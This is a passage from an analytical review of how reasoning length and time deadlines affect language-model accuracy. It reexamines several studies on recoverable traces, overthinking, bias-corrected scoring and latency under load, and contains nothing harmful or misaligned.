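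Harder problems became recoverable later in the trace. For Qwen3-32B, the average point rose from 13 percent of the trace on the easiest level to 32 percent on the hardest, and the other four configurations also had later averages on the hardest level. This seems to favour the extra-computation explanation, but more errors could also cause some of the delay, because a problem counts as recoverable only when at least six of eight continuations are correct. Suppose continuations succeed 95 percent of the time on an easy problem and 70 percent on a hard one, wherever in the trace they start. The easy problem will meet the criterion at the first cut 99 percent of the time, and the hard one only 55 percent. If the hard problem gets a fresh chance at every cut, it will first meet the criterion 18 percent of the way through on average, compared with 10 percent for the easy one. We can't tell how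 much of the measured delay errors explain without the full curves for each level.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Accuracy sometimes falls as the reasoning trace gets longer. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on questions about what people believe, want and feel. The hardest set, HiToM, has questions about nested beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the apple is, with up to four levels of nesting. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 percent on it at the lowest effort setting and 69.3 percent at the highest. The effort setting made little difference on the other two sets, which require less of this nested reasoning.

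Effort settings change what the model writes, so this comparison doesn't show whether o3 ever reached the right answers and then abandoned them. Gong and colleagues also limited the length of open models' reasoning traces directly. Qwen3-8B scored 48.1 percent with no limit, 55.8 percent with reasoning switched off, and 70.6 percent when they cut off its reasoning after at most 1,500 tokens. They conclude that long reasoning is harmful on complex questions of this kind.

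There may be a simpler reason for part of the gain. Wherever they could, Gong and colleagues limited each model's whole output to 2,048 tokens. A model still reasoning at that point would have had no chance to answer, while closing its trace at 1,500 tokens would have left it room to answer. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. English text usually has four or five characters per token, so a 2,048-token limit would fall at about that length. Some of the errors may therefore be unfinished answers. Counting responses with no answer separately from wrong ones would settle this.

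Wang and Zhu provide better evidence that later reasoning can overturn a right answer. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning early and took a majority vote among its continuations, accuracy rose from 75.6 to 81.4 percent, a gain of 29 of the 500 problems. They report that on these 29 problems, the original trace had reached the right answer and then replaced it, so the model had already done enough computation and would have done better by stopping.

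Accuracy can also fall because the model has become less likely to give one of the answers. Kou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on items from an earlier study of implied meaning. The model should accept what a speaker implies in some items and reject it in others, where the context cancels the implication, as in "Some students passed. In fact, they all did".

| | No reasoning | Up to 512 tokens | Complete trace |
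|---|---|---|---|
| Implication holds, and the model accepts it | 100.0% | 89.9% | 65.2% |
| Implication cancelled, and the model rejects it | 46.4% | 85.5% | 94.2% |

Testing only the first kind of item would suggest that reasoning steadily damaged the model's understanding, and testing only the second would suggest the opposite. We can combine the two results by counting acceptances in the first row as hits and failures to reject in the second as false alarms. Between 512 tokens and the complete trace, hits fell by almost 25 points, but d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of item, fell only from 2.3 to 2.0, so most of the apparent loss came from the model becoming more willing to reject items of either kind.

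A falling accuracy curve therefore needs three checks before it counts as evidence that reasoning does harm: excluding unfinished answers, using d′ or another score that corrects for a bias toward one answer, and following the same traces from cut to cut to count how many right answers turn wrong and how many wrong ones turn right. If right answers turn wrong, final accuracy leaves out questions the model had answered correctly earlier in the trace, and a hard set can end with lower accuracy than an easy one because the model reasoned for too long.

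### Seconds instead of tokens

In practical use, deadlines are usually set in seconds, and a late answer may be worthless. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, studied such deadlines with simulated decisions about laboratory samples. The model reads measurements of a sample and decides whether to accept or reject it. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns 0, apart from a tiny time penalty. If the answer is late, the system rejects the sample.

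One experiment compared two modes of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, one that answers directly and one that can reason first, under different deadlines, with 600 decisions at each. With 60 seconds allowed, the reasoning mode earned 0.123 points more per decision than the direct mode. With 2.1 seconds allowed, its advantage was 0.005 points. At that shorter deadline, 98.8 percent of the direct mode's answers arrived in time, compared with 54.5 percent of the reasoning mode's.

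The system discarded any reasoning that was unfinished at 2.1 seconds and rejected the sample, rather than forcing an answer. The result therefore doesn't mean that 2.1 seconds of reasoning made the decisions only slightly better. A forced answer at that point would have shown how far the reasoning had got.

The prompts also stated the deadline, and the model produced new answers for each deadline, so the deadline could have changed what the model answered as well as how long it took. To rule this out, Barazandeh and colleagues collected one answer from each mode for each of 1,200 new decisions, allowing 60 seconds, and then worked out which answers would have met a shorter deadline. They scored each answer by how much better it was on average than rejecting the sample.

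| Answers at the 2.1-second deadline | Share in time | Average gain, in time | Average gain, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 96.3% | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| Reasoning mode | 45.3% | 0.051 | 0.251 |

In the reasoning mode, late answers were about five times as valuable as those that arrived in time. The model used no reasoning tokens for 96 percent of the on-time answers, even though it was free to write some. The deadline had mostly removed the answers for which the model reasoned.

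The value delivered per decision is therefore the share of answers in time multiplied by the average value of those answers. For the reasoning mode, this is 0.4525 × 0.0509 = 0.023 points. Using the average value of all answers instead would give 0.4525 × 0.1605 = 0.073. In the formula for accuracy under a deadline, f × s + (1 − f) × g, the success rate s likewise has to come from the answers finished in time, which may be the easiest ones.

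The late answers may have been worth more because reasoning improved them, or because the model reasoned longer on decisions where there was more to gain. An answer that agrees with the automatic rejection earns nothing extra, even if it is good. Barazandeh and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the decision's difficulty. They also found no clear effect of the deadline on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model that already made good decisions when it answered directly.

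Late and wrong answers need separate columns. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 questions under a deadline.

| | Right and in time | Wrong and in time | Late | Accuracy if late counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 5 | 45 | 50% |
| Model B | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% |

With more time, model A could reach 95 percent accuracy if its late answers are right, but model B could reach 55 percent at most. Model A's failures look like unfinished computation and model B's look like errors, a difference the last column doesn't show.

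Barazandeh and colleagues sorted decisions by difficulty before giving them to any model. A decision was easy if two simple rules both chose the best action and hard if neither did. Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 2.8 seconds to answer on easy decisions and 7.8 on hard ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 took 1.3 and 10.2 seconds. Models that answered directly took about one second on both. Opus 5.5 chose the best action on 88 percent of the hard decisions, while the models that answered directly did so on 17 to 28 percent. These results are consistent with hard decisions needing more computation, but the models differ in many ways besides reasoning. A better test would compare forced answers from Opus 5.5 after different numbers of tokens.

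The time an answer takes also depends on how busy the machine is. When the researchers ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56, the share of reasoning answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2 to 1.4 percent. The answers were almost the same length, averaging 1,359 and 1,430 tokens, but the processor generated each answer at about half the speed. The model therefore took much longer to make the same decisions, although it did nearly the same amount of computation.
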